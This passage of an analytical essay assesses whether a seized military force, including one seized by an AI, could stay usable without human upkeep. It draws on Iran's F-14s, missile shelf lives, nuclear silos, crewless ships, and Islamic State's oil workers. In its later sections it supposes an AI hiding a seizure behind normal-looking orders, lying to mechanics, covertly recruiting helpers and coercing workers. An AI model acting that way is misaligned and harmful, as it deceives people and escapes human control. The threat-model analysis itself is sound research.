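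The revolution ended most of the remaining support. American technicians went home, and one Iranian pilot recalls in Smithsonian magazine's *Persian Cats* that many Iranian technicians left with them. He says the new regime jailed some of those who stayed and murdered several. Washington then imposed an embargo. According to The National Interest's *The F-14 Tomcat is the Backbone of the Iranian Air Force*, an Iranian agent asked the London office of Grumman, the F-14's manufacturer, for parts in 1981, but the US government refused to license the sale.

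The CIA's memorandum *Iran* (May 1980) says that few if any of the country's F-14s would be airworthy after December if they kept deteriorating at the same rate. Mechanics were already stripping some to repair others. The CIA added that parking the aircraft would not preserve them, because such sophisticated equipment develops faults when it isn't used. Anyone who seized aircraft and tried to preserve them by leaving them in the hangar might have the same problem.

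Iraq invaded in September 1980, before the forecast period ended, and Iran began to use the F-14s much more. Within days of the first clashes, about a dozen that had been out of use were patrolling the border. The government brought back pilots it had purged, some of whom trained new crews. The F-14s fought throughout the eight-year war.

The number of Iranian aircraft that could fly at any time is uncertain. The CIA's *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft* (1984) estimated it from satellite images, while the CIA's *Iran's Air Force* (1984) combined several kinds of intelligence. Smithsonian magazine relied heavily on interviews with Iranian crews. Later figures come from articles by aviation specialists, including The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats* and a Combat Aircraft article from about 2018.

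| Date | Estimated number of F-14s able to fly | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 1980 | 30 of 76 | CIA |
| End of 1983 | 14–20 | CIA |
| July 1984 | 10–15 of 70 | CIA |
| 1984 | 40 | Smithsonian magazine |
| 1986 | 25 | Smithsonian magazine |
| 1980–88, overall | 20–30 | Michigan Public |
| 1990s and 2000s | about 24 | The Space Review |
| About 2018 | about 45 of 62, "in varying states" | Combat Aircraft |
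| Early 2026 | about 10 | Michigan Public |

The estimates for 1984 differ by a factor of about three. The CIA's image analysts assumed that an aircraft hidden in a shelter was out of use if they saw no signs of activity, so they may have missed some that flew rarely. The Iranian crews had reason to be proud of their work and may have remembered times when more aircraft were working. The sources also mean different things by "operational". In its September 1984 study, the CIA estimated that Iran had 65 to 80 working fighters of all types, or possibly as many as 120 if aircraft without the equipment or weapons to fight were included. The 45 aircraft in Combat Aircraft's article probably include many with serious faults.

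Despite these disagreements, the decline was clearly much slower than in Afghanistan. By the CIA's figures, the number of working F-14s fell from 30 to between 10 and 15 in 46 months, which implies a halving time of between two and a half and four years. Smithsonian magazine's figures for 1984 and 1986 imply about three years. Neither estimate covers the 19 months between the revolution and the war, when the number may have fallen fastest. Even if all 76 F-14s had worked at the start, a fall to 30 over those months would imply a halving time of about 14 months, and the halving time would be longer if fewer had worked.

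The decline was also uneven. The CIA's image analysts found that Iran's number of working fighters and transport aircraft rose slightly in the second half of 1983, although they had expected losses and breakdowns to reduce it. They suggested that Iran had become better at cannibalizing aircraft for parts or had begun to fly aircraft with some systems broken.

Iran's F-14s remained flyable long after their main weapon, the Phoenix missile, had become largely unavailable. The missile needs coolant, special batteries and working electronics. By 1984 the CIA thought few were usable, and according to Smithsonian magazine, a lack of batteries halted their use in 1986. An analyst quoted by Michigan Public says instead that Iran fired almost all of its Phoenixes during the Iran-Iraq War. Either way, a count of flyable aircraft overstates how much of the original fighting power was left.

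The F-14s still had some value without all their missiles. Iran used them mainly to guard places such as its oil terminal on Khark Island, and their crews could use the powerful radar to direct other fighters. Iranian pilots told Smithsonian magazine that one or two F-14s could often make an Iraqi formation turn back. The pilots had an interest in saying so, but American pilots reported that Iraqi aircraft behaved similarly in the 1991 war. A few working aircraft can deter an opponent that does not know how many there are or what they can still do.

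### Where Iran found parts and mechanics

Iran's mechanics took most of the early replacement parts from other F-14s. If the CIA's figures for July 1984 are right, there were four to six grounded F-14s for each one that flew. But the CIA reported that Iran's grounded fighters, of all types, had almost no useful parts left. That shortage could have ended F-14 flights within a few years, but Iran kept finding other sources of parts.

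Smuggling was one way Iran got parts for its F-14s. The CIA found that tyres and seats were easy to buy and that dealers would supply some electronics at inflated prices, but parts that only the F-14 used were almost impossible to obtain in 1984. They later became at least a little easier to get. In 1985, US authorities arrested eight people in an investigation of F-14 parts stolen from the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk, and further arrests followed over the next decades. When the US Navy retired its own F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon had them shredded so that no parts could reach Iran.

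Local manufacture took longer. The CIA noted in 1984 that Iran's state aircraft company was trying to make engine parts for the F-4, an older American fighter, without much success, even with help from Swiss and Filipino technicians. Over the following years, Iranian engineers learned to copy some important F-14 components and adapted the Hawk, an American ground-launched missile, for launch from aircraft. The sources don't include the share of parts Iran made itself, so it is hard to tell whether manufacture or smuggling mattered more.

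None of this would have helped without mechanics. Smithsonian magazine blames the wartime decline on heavy flying and a shortage of qualified maintainers, and rejects the usual explanation that Iran lacked parts. The CIA emphasised parts, but it also reported that about 120 foreign technicians did or supervised the hardest work. Both accounts could be right if some jobs lacked parts and others lacked skilled mechanics, since a skilled mechanic can sometimes repair a component that a less skilled one would have to replace. The regime also kept some specialists at work against their will, and ground crew sabotaged several fighters.

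In early 2026, 47 years after the revolution, the aviation historian Tom Cooper believed about ten of Iran's F-14s could still fly. The fleet's latest known losses came from attacks rather than wear. Israel released videos of strikes on five F-14s in June 2025, and satellite images from March 2026 show at least eight apparently destroyed at Isfahan. Cooper thinks some of those were wooden decoys, so a few real ones may survive.

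### Why a few aircraft can last for years

Forecasters underestimated how long weapons would stay usable in both Iran and Afghanistan. The CIA assumed that the existing rate of decline would continue and made little allowance for Iran adapting. Those who predicted that the Taliban's Black Hawks would last only a few months probably did much the same. The American advisers' warning of January 2021 proved more accurate, because it was about staying combat-effective in an intense war, and the Black Hawks lost half their readiness almost as soon as the contractors left.

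A small addition to the arithmetic of decay helps explain why both can be true. Suppose that a share *f* of the working aircraft breaks down each month and that mechanics can return *k* aircraft to service each month. The fleet stops shrinking when breakdowns equal repairs, at a size of

*N* = *k*/*f*

If a quarter of the working aircraft break down each month and mechanics can repair two a month, the fleet settles at eight working aircraft. A fleet that starts with 40 loses ten in the first month and regains only two. After ten months it has about ten working aircraft and hardly shrinks after that. An analyst who saw only the first two months would probably predict that no working aircraft would be left within about a year.

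The formula also implies that if flying half as much halves the breakdowns, the same mechanics can support 16 aircraft. The Taliban flew little, and Iran saved its F-14s for a few important tasks. Over longer periods, *k* changes too. It falls as mechanics use up the wrecks, and it rises if they find new suppliers or learn new repairs, as Iran's mechanics did.

Some aircraft prove unusable even while their supplier still supports them. The United States spent nearly half a billion dollars on 20 refurbished G.222 transport aircraft for the Afghans. Cunningham and Windrem report that the planes broke down so often in Afghan conditions that the US Air Force sold them for scrap, although American support was still available. The F-14s and Black Hawks are famous partly because they lasted, so they may give too favourable an impression of how well a fleet can operate without its supplier.

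A seizer with a few hundred cooperative mechanics, many damaged aircraft and no urgent need to fly might do about as well as the Taliban. It could keep a small force usable for years and threaten people who had no air defences. The sceptical claim that all seized aircraft would be useless within weeks is too strong in this case.

If the seizer has no human workforce, *k* is zero and the fleet eventually shrinks to zero. Wrecks and smuggled parts are no help without people to fit them. Such a fleet would decline even faster than the Afghan Air Force did in June 2021, the fastest decline of the three, because the Afghans still had contractors, hundreds of their own mechanics, and crews to refuel and arm the aircraft after every flight. Without any of these people, most aircraft would be out of use after their first landing.

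Iran and the Taliban also had safe places to work. In 1984, nearly four years into the war with Iraq, none of Iran's nine fighter bases had significant war damage, according to the CIA. The Taliban repaired their aircraft after their own war ended. Governments trying to stop a seized air force would have good reason to bomb its hangars, so whoever seized it might not get the months or years these repairs took, even with willing mechanics.

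## Which weapons can go months or years without upkeep?

Many missiles can sit untouched for years before use. Most also fly only once, unlike the aircraft that Iran and the Taliban kept flying, which needed mechanics because each one had to fly many times. Premise 1 of the sceptical argument, that weapons need continuing inputs, is weakest for missiles that can be stored this way.

### Sealed rounds

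A sealed round is a missile that stays in a closed container until launch and needs little or no servicing. The container keeps out damp and dust, and often doubles as the launch tube. Most sealed rounds burn solid propellant, a mixture of fuel and oxidiser cast into the motor at the factory, so nobody has to fill a tank. Many also carry thermal batteries, which can be stored for decades with almost no loss of power because their salt conducts no current until a small pyrotechnic charge melts it at launch.

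A US Army missile must survive 10 to 20 years in storage with only minor losses in reliability, according to *Challenges in Missile Life Cycle System Engineering* (Howard and Davis, 1997). *PAC-3 Missile 30-Year Life Cycle and Streamlining* (Danesh, 1997) describes how the Army planned to maintain its newest Patriot interceptor. For a set period, the missile would need no maintenance beyond jobs such as touching up the paint, and its reliability would decline at a predictable rate. Technicians would then test it and replace whatever had degraded.

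The official lives of several American missiles appear below. The Department of Defense's *GMLRS/GMLRS AW MSAR* (2023) gives the figures for GMLRS, a guided rocket that the Army fires from trucks. *Tactical Tomahawk Modernization*, from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), gives those for the Tomahawk, and Defense Daily's *Army Approves Raytheon Patriot Missile Operational Life Extension* gives those for older Patriots.

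| Missile | Official life | Work due along the way |
|---|---|---|
| GMLRS Unitary (single warhead) | 15 years, after an extension | Sample testing |
| GMLRS DPICM (older type, scatters small bomblets) | 18 years, extended from 10 | Reliability testing unfunded by 2023 |
| Tomahawk Block IV (cruise missile) | 30 years | New parts at 15 years |
| Older Patriot interceptors | 45 years, extended from 30 | Recertification at 15 and 30 years |
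| Patriot PAC-3 | 30 years, as planned in 1997 | Testing and new parts at the end of each certification period |

A missile can still work after its shelf life ends. AMRDEC's *Success Stories*, from the Army's missile research centre, defines shelf life as the time during which a missile stays safe, acceptably reliable and able to perform as expected. The owner decides what is acceptable, so whoever seized old missiles could choose to accept lower reliability. Army commanders did so with the bomblet version of GMLRS, which the Army stopped buying in 2005 but kept for emergency use in wartime. Even the youngest of these rockets were about 18 years old by the end of 2023.

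Suppose, for illustration, that one missile in a hundred goes bad each year in storage. Of 100 missiles, about 86 would still work after 15 years and 74 after 30. The expected loss in the first month after seizure would be less than a tenth of one missile. If one sortie in ten ended with a fault that grounded the aircraft, a fleet without repairs would lose half its aircraft within seven sorties each.

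Flight tests also show high reliability. GMLRS Unitary rockets succeeded in 199 of 214 attempts, and a newer version with a different warhead succeeded in 109 of 110. The Pentagon approved the newer version for production eight years after the Unitary, so age may explain part of the gap, but design changes may too.

### What goes wrong in storage

The rocket motor is usually the main concern. *International Review of In-Service Surveillance of Composite Propellant Rocket Motors* (Spearing-Ewyn, Jaansalu and Hollands, 2025) reports a survey of governments and companies in 11 countries, nearly all NATO members. Respondents considered two kinds of ageing the most dangerous. The propellant can harden, which makes it more likely to crack, or layers inside the motor can separate. A crack or a separation can expose extra propellant to the flame, so that too much burns at once and the motor bursts.

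Propellant may also age faster than its owners assume. The South China Morning Post reports that Chinese researchers concluded this after artificially ageing a mixture used in many long-range missiles. Such tests typically heat samples so that years of chemical change happen in weeks, and estimating the equivalent time at normal temperatures involves some guesswork. The finding hardly matters to a seizer that wants to use a missile this year, though it does matter to a government that hopes to keep one for 40 years.

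Rubber seals dry out and let in moisture, which corrodes contacts, and some batteries slowly lose their charge. Howard and Davis warned in 1997 that the cheap plastic-cased chips in commercial electronics had not yet proved reliable in long-term storage. *Stinger maintenance work to increase service life, reliability* (Jackson, 2017) reports that when technicians at an ammunition plant in Oklahoma began renewing Stingers, which are shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, they replaced the rocket motors, warheads, gas generators and drying cartridges.

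The U.S. Army tests samples of its missiles every year to find such faults before the missiles are needed in a war. It takes some apart to test the components, fires others, and inspects many more without damaging them. The Army's *Army researchers extend missile system shelf life* (2015) credits this programme with raising the average shelf life of Army missiles from 7.9 to 22.6 years.

Most of that gain is in knowledge, because testing can show that the original estimate was too cautious but doesn't slow ageing. A seizer that stopped testing would know less about which missiles to trust, but they would age no faster. According to AMRDEC, inspectors check about 5,000 missiles a year and remove the bad ones, which has typically raised the reliability of the stock at each site by two to seven per cent. Without inspectors, a few more shots in every hundred would probably fail, and the seizer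 could make up for that by firing more missiles at each target.

Renewing a missile, however, takes a specialised workforce. In 2022 the Army had about 2,700 Stingers it considered too old to use. The U.S. Army reports that the Oklahoma plant expected to save 40 per cent of them and saved about 70 per cent, in roughly a year. Some repairs used parts from other expired missiles. The manufacturer carries out the Tomahawk's 15-year renewal at a factory in Arkansas, replacing the parts with limited lives, according to NAVAIR's *Navy completes first delivery of Block V Tomahawk Missile* (2021). Whoever seized the missiles would lose access to this work, but most missiles would not need it for years.

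### Missiles on alert age faster

Long shelf lives apply to missiles that are switched off. In March 2000 the US Army finished replacing hundreds of Patriots in South Korea and the Middle East after finding faults in missiles that crews had kept powered up and ready to fire. Garamone (2000), in *Army Replaces Hundreds of Patriot Missiles*, reports that the manufacturer's warranty covered only six months in that state, although commanders could keep missiles in it for years. The missiles were three to about ten years old. The Army found the faults because it sent 50 to 70 missiles a year to a depot in Texas for longer tests.

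An AI without helpers could fire only the missiles already in launchers. This is a real difficulty because those missiles are the most likely to be powered up, and they wear out sooner than missiles in a bunker. In the Patriot case, though, they still took years to develop faults, and a general told reporters that the faults probably would not have mattered if crews had needed to fire.

The launcher is more likely to fail first. A Patriot launcher needs a running generator and commands from a control station, which depends on a radar, and all of these need fuel, filters and repairs. A truck that fires GMLRS needs a crew to drive and reload it. Sealing the round moves most of the daily upkeep from the missile to the equipment around it, where the shortest-clock rule still applies. A sealed round helps the seizer most when the launcher is simple or one salvo is enough.

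### Mines and one-way attack drones

A sea mine may need no launcher after a ship or aircraft has laid it. It floats on a cable or lies on the seabed until a vessel touches it or sets off its sensors. The explosive lasts for decades, and navies still clear mines from both world wars out of the Baltic. Many of these no longer work as designed, but they can still explode.

Modern mines that detect a ship by its sound or magnetism need batteries, which limit their active life to months or a few years. Some older designs don't have this limit, because a ship's hull breaks a glass tube when it hits the mine, releasing the acid that powers the detonator. In 1988 an Iranian mine of a 1908 design nearly sank the American frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts.

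An AI that has only hacked a network would struggle to use mines. People have to arm stored mines, load them and carry them out to sea, and mines already in the water usually have no connection through which anyone could take control of them. An AI with human helpers or a seized minelaying vessel could use mines to close a harbour for a long time, but it might be unable to switch them off in return for a concession.

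One-way attack drones, such as Iran's Shahed and the American LUCAS, are closer to missiles. They fly to a target and explode there, so their small engines need to run only once. A rocket booster typically launches them from a rack on a truck. Israel's Harpy, an older drone that hunts radars, is stored in a sealed container that is also its launcher.

Public shelf-life figures for these drones are scarce, partly because armies began using them in large numbers only in the 2020s. Their boosters, seals and batteries should age much as a missile's do. Petrol goes stale within months, so a drone stored with a full tank keeps less well than one fuelled just before launch. Unlike the FPV drones in Ukraine's depots, a drone that follows a stored route has no video link that new jammers could make obsolete. A dry, well-packed drone could plausibly work after several years, but someone would have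 to put it on the launch rack and, in many cases, fuel it.

### Nuclear missiles

A long-range nuclear missile in a silo combines a warhead that ages over years with a launch site that needs support every day.

The best-known clock in the warhead is tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Most modern warheads contain a small amount of it to increase the power of the explosion. Half of any quantity of tritium decays in about 12.3 years, so the share left after *t* years is

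*N*/*N*₀ = 2^(−*t*/12.3)

Tritium decays by about 5.5 per cent a year, so about 75 per cent remains after five years and 57 per cent after ten. Technicians therefore replace the tritium containers on a schedule, early enough that the warhead still works as designed just before each replacement. They also replace other parts with limited lives, including the neutron generators that help start the chain reaction.

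If these exchanges stopped, an arsenal would degrade gradually because its warheads are due for exchange on different dates. In a hypothetical arsenal with exchanges every six years at evenly spread dates, a sixth of the warheads would be overdue after one year. An overdue warhead might still work normally, and one whose tritium had run too low could still produce a smaller nuclear explosion.

The rest of the warhead ages more slowly. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, judged in 2006 that the plutonium in most American warhead types would last at least a century. How long the electronics will last is less certain, since they sit beside radioactive material for decades. Sandia National Laboratories began a 30-year study in 2006 to measure how they age inside one submarine-launched warhead, according to Mobility Engineering's *Studies Look at Long-Term Aging of Electronics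 in Nuclear Weapons*.

The missile that carries the warhead also lasts for decades, but its reliability becomes less certain with age. The first Minuteman II missiles entered service in the mid-1960s. In 1990, GAO's *Minuteman Weapon System* questioned whether they were still reliable enough, because their guidance computers and third-stage motors had deteriorated. The Air Force also had too few spare missiles for test flights, so it could not be sure how bad the problem was. In the 2000s, the Air Force had the motors of the later Minuteman III refilled with new propellant.

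Without upkeep, missiles in silos would probably drop off alert long before their warheads ran short of tritium. The United States has about 400 Minuteman III missiles on alert in silos on the Great Plains. Each missile's guidance system runs day and night so that it is always ready, which takes steady power and cooling. The electricity normally comes from the public grid, with diesel generators and batteries as backup. Two officers are on duty in each underground launch centre around the clock, while technicians and guards travel between the silos. If power, fuel deliveries and repairs all stopped, the missiles would probably drop off alert within days or weeks, whereas the warheads would lose less than half of one per cent of their tritium in a month.

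How long seized nuclear missiles stay usable therefore depends on how long the site keeps running. The 12-year half-life doesn't show that they would last for years, or that they would soon decay. A missile launched on the first day needs no further support.

Missiles based on trucks or submarines need crews and maintenance. Russia and China carry some solid-fuel missiles in sealed canisters on large trucks, which comes closer to a sealed round, but the trucks need drivers, fuel and repairs. An American ballistic-missile submarine is nuclear-powered and typically spends 77 days at sea, then 35 in port for maintenance. It needs more than a hundred sailors, who would have to cooperate with the seizer or believe their orders were genuine.

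### A ship with no room for a crew

Missiles can go without upkeep because they stay inactive until launch. The USX-1 Defiant, a 55-metre ship, was designed to do so while operating continuously. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for experimental technology, had it built without cabins, a kitchen or passageways. DARPA's *NOMARS*, named after the No Manning Required Ship programme, describes a design with "no provision, allowance, or expectation for humans on board".

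The Defiant, an uncrewed ship, has nobody aboard to repair a failed pump, so its designers rely on spare capacity that takes over when something breaks. The ship is due to test a power system of four identical 200-kilowatt generators, spread around the ship, that need little maintenance. *Hyliion USX-1 Defiant USV Chosen as Launch Platform* (Marine Technology News, 2026) gives the lack of onboard servicing as a reason for the design.

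If a hypothetical ship has one generator with a 20 per cent chance of failing during a year, it has an 80 per cent chance of finishing the year with power. If it has four such generators and can manage on any two, the chance rises to about 97 per cent. This assumes that the failures are independent, but dirty fuel or a software error could stop all four at once.

DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo* says the USX-1 Defiant is designed to operate at sea for up to a year without human intervention. Naval News' *Serco, DARPA Launch NOMARS USX-1 Defiant* reports that an engineer at Serco, which built the ship, gave a target of 90 per cent reliability over that year.

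The trials so far have been much shorter. In September 2025 the Defiant sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles from Washington state to southern California in five days. It spent a week on tests around a naval base, then covered another 1,000 miles and reached Long Beach by the end of the month. Neither passage can have lasted more than about two weeks. Engineers spent the winter improving its reliability and robustness, and it returned to the water in February 2026. DARPA's *System Improvements Testing Underway* (2026) reports that the ship was testing its autonomy and control software in March. DARPA's updates to that point include no endurance result.

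Work on the electrical system was still going on in November. Seapower's *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026), a press release from the supplier, describes equipment under development that is meant to detect faults and recover from them without a technician. It also says that the ship can stay at sea without people for up to 90 days, a quarter of DARPA's figure. Both figures are targets. The Defiant has made an ocean passage and entered and left harbour with nobody aboard, but it has not been shown to go months without a mechanic.

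Fuel would also run out well before a year. Naval Technology lists the ship's range as 7,000 nautical miles, which it would cover in about 32 days at the average speed of its first voyage. To sail at that speed for a year, it would have to refuel about 11 times. It could make its fuel last longer by drifting, if its task allowed that.

DARPA therefore developed a way to refuel at sea. DARPA's *Automated fueling-at-sea test completed for unmanned surface vehicle program* (2024) describes the first trial, between two other experimental ships. One passed a line to the other, connected a fuelling probe and pumped water instead of fuel. Both ships had people aboard, but those on the receiving ship only watched. In September 2025 the Defiant took on water in the same way with nobody aboard.

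The method removes the need for sailors to handle hoses on the receiving ship, but people still do this work on the ship that supplies the fuel. A seizer would need their cooperation every month or so, or a tanker that could automate their part too. The Defiant also needs a shipyard eventually. Its simple hull is meant to let yards that service yachts and tugs do the work, which would give a seizer more places to go for repairs, but all of them would depend on human workers.

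### What weapons give up to last unattended

Some machines run for years without repair because they are built for places mechanics can't reach. A modern GPS satellite has a design life of 15 years. It has few moving parts, runs on solar power and carries duplicates of its most important equipment. But people on the ground regularly send it corrections, and it can only help weapons navigate. Solar aircraft come closer to a machine that can wait over a target. In 2025 a Zephyr, a solar drone with a 25-metre wingspan, flew for 67 days. It weighs about as much as an adult and carries a few kilograms of equipment, enough for a camera or a radio relay but not for a normal guided bomb.

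Fighters and tanks are among the weapons that need the most upkeep because they are heavy, powerful and reusable. A fighter's engines have to survive thousands of hours of heat and vibration, whereas a Tomahawk's engine runs for a few hours at most. As a tank drives, its tracks wear down, its air filters clog and it leaks oil. Parking it slows the wear, but its parts still age. Since 2022, Russia has brought large numbers of Soviet tanks out of open-air storage, and many needed work at a repair plant before they could be used in combat. Much of the Soviet ammunition stored over the same decades needed far less work.

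For an ordinary army, a fighter is worth the upkeep because it can be reused. If one sortie in ten ends with a fault that grounds the aircraft, it flies ten sorties on average before it needs repair. At two bombs per sortie, it can drop 20 bombs in that time, and mechanics can multiply that total many times by repairing it. Without people to refuel and rearm it, however, a fighter can be used only once, like a missile, and it keeps less well in storage.

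A force chosen to last without people would therefore consist largely of loaded launchers rather than aircraft, perhaps on ships like the Defiant. The Defiant is a bare hull without weapons, but Serco has shown models of it with a missile launcher on deck, and has proposed a larger crewless ship with 16 missile cells. If the larger ship worked as intended, it could wait at sea for months with its missiles sealed. After 16 shots, it would have to return to a pier where people could reload it.

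## Would the people who supply a seized force stop?

Even a crewless missile ship needs people to reload it. According to premise 3 of the sceptical argument, those people would stop work. Whether they would stop depends on what they know about who is giving the orders and on what the seizer can offer or threaten.

| Situation | What the seizer must be able to do | What would bring it to light |
|---|---|---|
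| Nobody knows that control has changed | Send orders that pass the usual checks, and keep records that match what people see | A hostile act, a conversation with the supposed sender, a stock count that doesn't add up |
| People know, but take pay or accept the seizer's case | Reach the right people and pay or convince them | Anyone who turns down the offer and reports it |
| People work under threat | Watch the work and punish refusal | Escapes, missing staff, messages to families |
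| People refuse, leave or sabotage the equipment | Replace them, and tell sabotage from ordinary faults | They already know, and can tell others |

A seizure could pass through several of these situations as more people found out.

### Orders that look normal

Mechanics and fuel crews often don't know why an aircraft is flying. They fill requests that arrive through the usual system, so an AI that controlled that system could keep a force supplied without persuading anyone. This would be easiest in wartime, when crews load live missiles every day and a seized force could keep fighting the same enemy. In peacetime, an order to arm 20 drones would raise questions, and someone might ask the commander who had supposedly given it.

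While a seizure stays hidden, supplies keep coming, so the seizer may have full tanks and magazines when it acts. An open attack or an ultimatum would reveal the seizure, so secrecy only postpones the supply problem. During a war, using the weapons might not reveal it as quickly, because a strike on the wrong building could pass for a mistake for days.

There is no publicly known case of an AI secretly commanding an armed force, but human plotters have relied on people not knowing whom they were helping. After the failed coup in Turkey in July 2016, many conscripts said their officers had told them they were going on an exercise. Tanker aircraft from Incirlik air base refuelled the plotters' fighters in flight that night, though some of the tanker crews may have known about the plot. Loyal forces and crowds defeated the coup within a day, before a lack of supplies could have stopped it.

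### The oil workers of Islamic State

When the jihadist group Islamic State captured oil fields in Syria and Iraq in 2013 and 2014, many of the people who ran the fields worked for the group, knowing who it was. According to the Financial Times' *How oil fuels ISIS* (2015), the group sent engineers into two Iraqi fields on the day it took them, and a recruiter told one former oil worker that he could name his salary. Iraq Oil Report's *Armed with intel, U.S. strikes curtail IS oil sector* describes records, captured by American special forces in May 2015, of about 125 members of the group managing some 1,600 oil workers, many of them from abroad. The group vetted these workers for sympathy with its cause and offered "globally competitive" pay while oil companies elsewhere were cutting jobs.

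The group also relied on people who weren't members. In a 2015 internal document published by the Combating Terrorism Center (2024) at the US Military Academy, an official reports that he appointed ordinary local people to oversee purchases of fuel and spare parts and to repair the wells in one sector. He had also placed trusted informants at the wells.

*How much oil is the Islamic state group producing?* (Do, Shapiro and colleagues, 2017) estimates the group's output from satellite measurements of the heat from burning waste gas. Output fell by 71 per cent, from about 56,000 barrels a day in the second half of 2014 to 35,000 in 2015 and 16,000 in 2016. The World Bank reports that these estimates are close to the group's captured records. Iraq Oil Report gives a higher figure for 2014 and early 2015, over 70,000 barrels a day in the best months, but it inferred this from revenue and uncertain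 prices.

Princeton University's *Satellite Imagery Reveals Decline in ISIS Oil Production* (2017) points out that output fell long before ISIS lost its fields. The Financial Times blamed ageing fields and the lack of foreign companies' technology. Crude extraction methods had already damaged the Syrian fields since 2011, according to Energy Intelligence (2014). Bombing later made the decline worse. Workers got some facilities running again within days of the early air strikes, but from October 2015 American planners targeted equipment that would be especially hard to replace. American forces also destroyed nearly 400 tanker trucks. None of these accounts names a walkout by the workers as a main cause, so the equipment seems to have failed before the supply of labour did.

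An oil well can keep working with much less support than a fighter jet. Many of the group's 200 or so wells had enough natural pressure to flow without pumps. A gas processing plant is a closer comparison. *The War Over Syria's Gas Fields* (Sayigh, 2015) reports that the one plant the group held near Deir Ezzor ran far below its normal level because of damage and missed maintenance.

At other plants, the group got help from its enemy, the Syrian government, which needed the gas for its power stations. The government kept paying the engineers at captured gas plants, according to the Financial Times article *The Isis economy*, and workers there said it also sent spare parts from abroad and its own repair specialists. Sayigh describes a similar deal at a dam on the Euphrates. Solomon and Mhidi, in *The dealmakers*, interviewed a young engineer who spent a frightening year at one of the gas plants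 for $80 a month. Newsweek reports that Islamic State also taxed the salaries that the Syrian and Iraqi governments were still paying to state employees in its territory.

This is the clearest evidence against premise 3, because a fully informed supplier kept supplying when stopping would have hurt it more. A government might likewise keep the power on at a seized base if the same line fed a city, or leave technicians at seized nuclear missiles for fear of an accident. But Damascus was keeping its own electricity on. It's hard to imagine a government agreeing to load bombs onto aircraft that were about to attack it, except under an even worse threat.

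### What AI persuasion has achieved so far

Islamic State had believers and armed men as well as money. An AI might have to rely more on persuasion, and RAND's team listed the ability to persuade people to help among the requirements for an AI to cause human extinction. The best measurements of that ability come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which analysed almost 19,000 text conversations, most of them attempts by an AI or a person to change someone's mind. On British policy questions, the AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did.

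In the last experiment, either an AI or a professional fundraiser tried to get people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who had talked to a fundraiser gave about 7p more and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more.

The AI's advantage on policy questions seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants could hardly tell a persuader who made false claims from one who didn't. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

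Hackenburg and colleagues call the donation low-stakes. The money was a bonus from the study, the cause was a popular charity, and nobody was arguing the other side. A mechanic whom an AI asks to arm a hostile force could face prison or death, might be helping to kill people she knows, and would probably hear from her commanders and family that she must refuse. Her response can't be estimated from a threefold advantage over fundraisers. The fading of the effect over months is less reassuring, because loading a missile takes only hours.

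An AI could also lie about the task. A mechanic who believes that traitors are about to attack her base needs little persuading to arm its aircraft. Deceiving people in this way seems a more plausible use of persuasive skill than winning them over to the AI's side, but it works only until they learn the truth.

If a seizer recruits openly, anyone who refuses can report the approach. Suppose one mechanic in ten agrees to help, and one in 20 of those who refuse reports the approach. To find ten helpers, the seizer has to approach about 100 mechanics, and the chance that none of the 90 who refuse reports it is 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1 per cent. The seizer could improve those odds by picking likely helpers in advance or by hiding who was really asking.

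### Work under threat

A state can make people who hate it work for it, as Nazi Germany did. *Forced Labor in the Third Reich* (Spoerer 2010) describes how German recruiters in occupied Europe first offered wages, then threatened families' food rations and benefits when they fell short of Berlin's targets, and finally seized people in raids. Germany brought in about 13.5 million foreign workers, prisoners of war and camp prisoners, of whom Spoerer counts only 10 to 20 per cent as volunteers.

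In tunnels near Nordhausen, concentration camp prisoners assembled the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile and one of the most complicated weapons of the Second World War. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp*, the first prisoners arrived in August 1943, but output did not reach 600 to 700 missiles a month until September 1944, and it never met the target of 900. Between five and six thousand prisoners worked on the assembly lines with two to three thousand German civilians. More than 20,000 people died in the camp system, many of them while digging tunnels.

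The SS hanged prisoners for sabotage, often with little proof. According to the museum's account, the missiles often failed because of technical problems, and the prisoners' mostly individual acts of sabotage don't explain the failures. Terror kept a difficult weapon in production, but production took a year to reach full output. A seizer whose aircraft need servicing after their first landing couldn't wait nearly that long, so it would have to take over a workforce that already knows the job.

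Forced workers also got less done. *Did Firms Profit from Concentration Camp Labour?* (Spoerer, 2020) estimates that camp prisoners were about half as productive as their German counterparts in skilled metalwork and about a third as productive in construction. *War, Coal, and Forced Labor* (Jopp) puts the figure at 32 per cent for prisoners of war in German coal mines during the First World War. Hunger and abuse explain much of this, so the figures don't isolate the effect of unwillingness. German officials learned that better food and pay raised output disproportionately. The V-2 factory gave prisoners bonus vouchers, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Wonder Weapons and Slave Labor* (2020) notes that the need for quality led to slightly better treatment in 1944, although the beatings and hangings continued.

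Coerced mechanics who work at half speed might still be enough for a seizer. If willing mechanics could sustain eight aircraft, coerced ones would sustain four, which could be plenty to threaten a city without air defences.

Supervision is a bigger obstacle. The SS had guards in the camp, and Islamic State had secret police overseeing its wells. An AI without human followers would have to work from a distance, watching people through cameras and threatening them with blackmail or the weapons themselves. An armed drone can circle over a hangar, but it eventually has to land, and then it depends on the people it was guarding. Those people also know how to disable an aircraft, as ground crew in revolutionary Iran did. An AI that read every sensor might catch bad work sooner than the SS could, but it might already have lost the aircraft by then.

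### Workers with cameras and earpieces

If the skilled people refused, a seizer might try to manage with unskilled ones. Ajeya Cotra described a version of this idea to the journalist Timothy B. Lee (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). She imagined an AI population that survives on the labour of about a thousand people without special training, who wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI tells them. Lee agreed that something like this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do.

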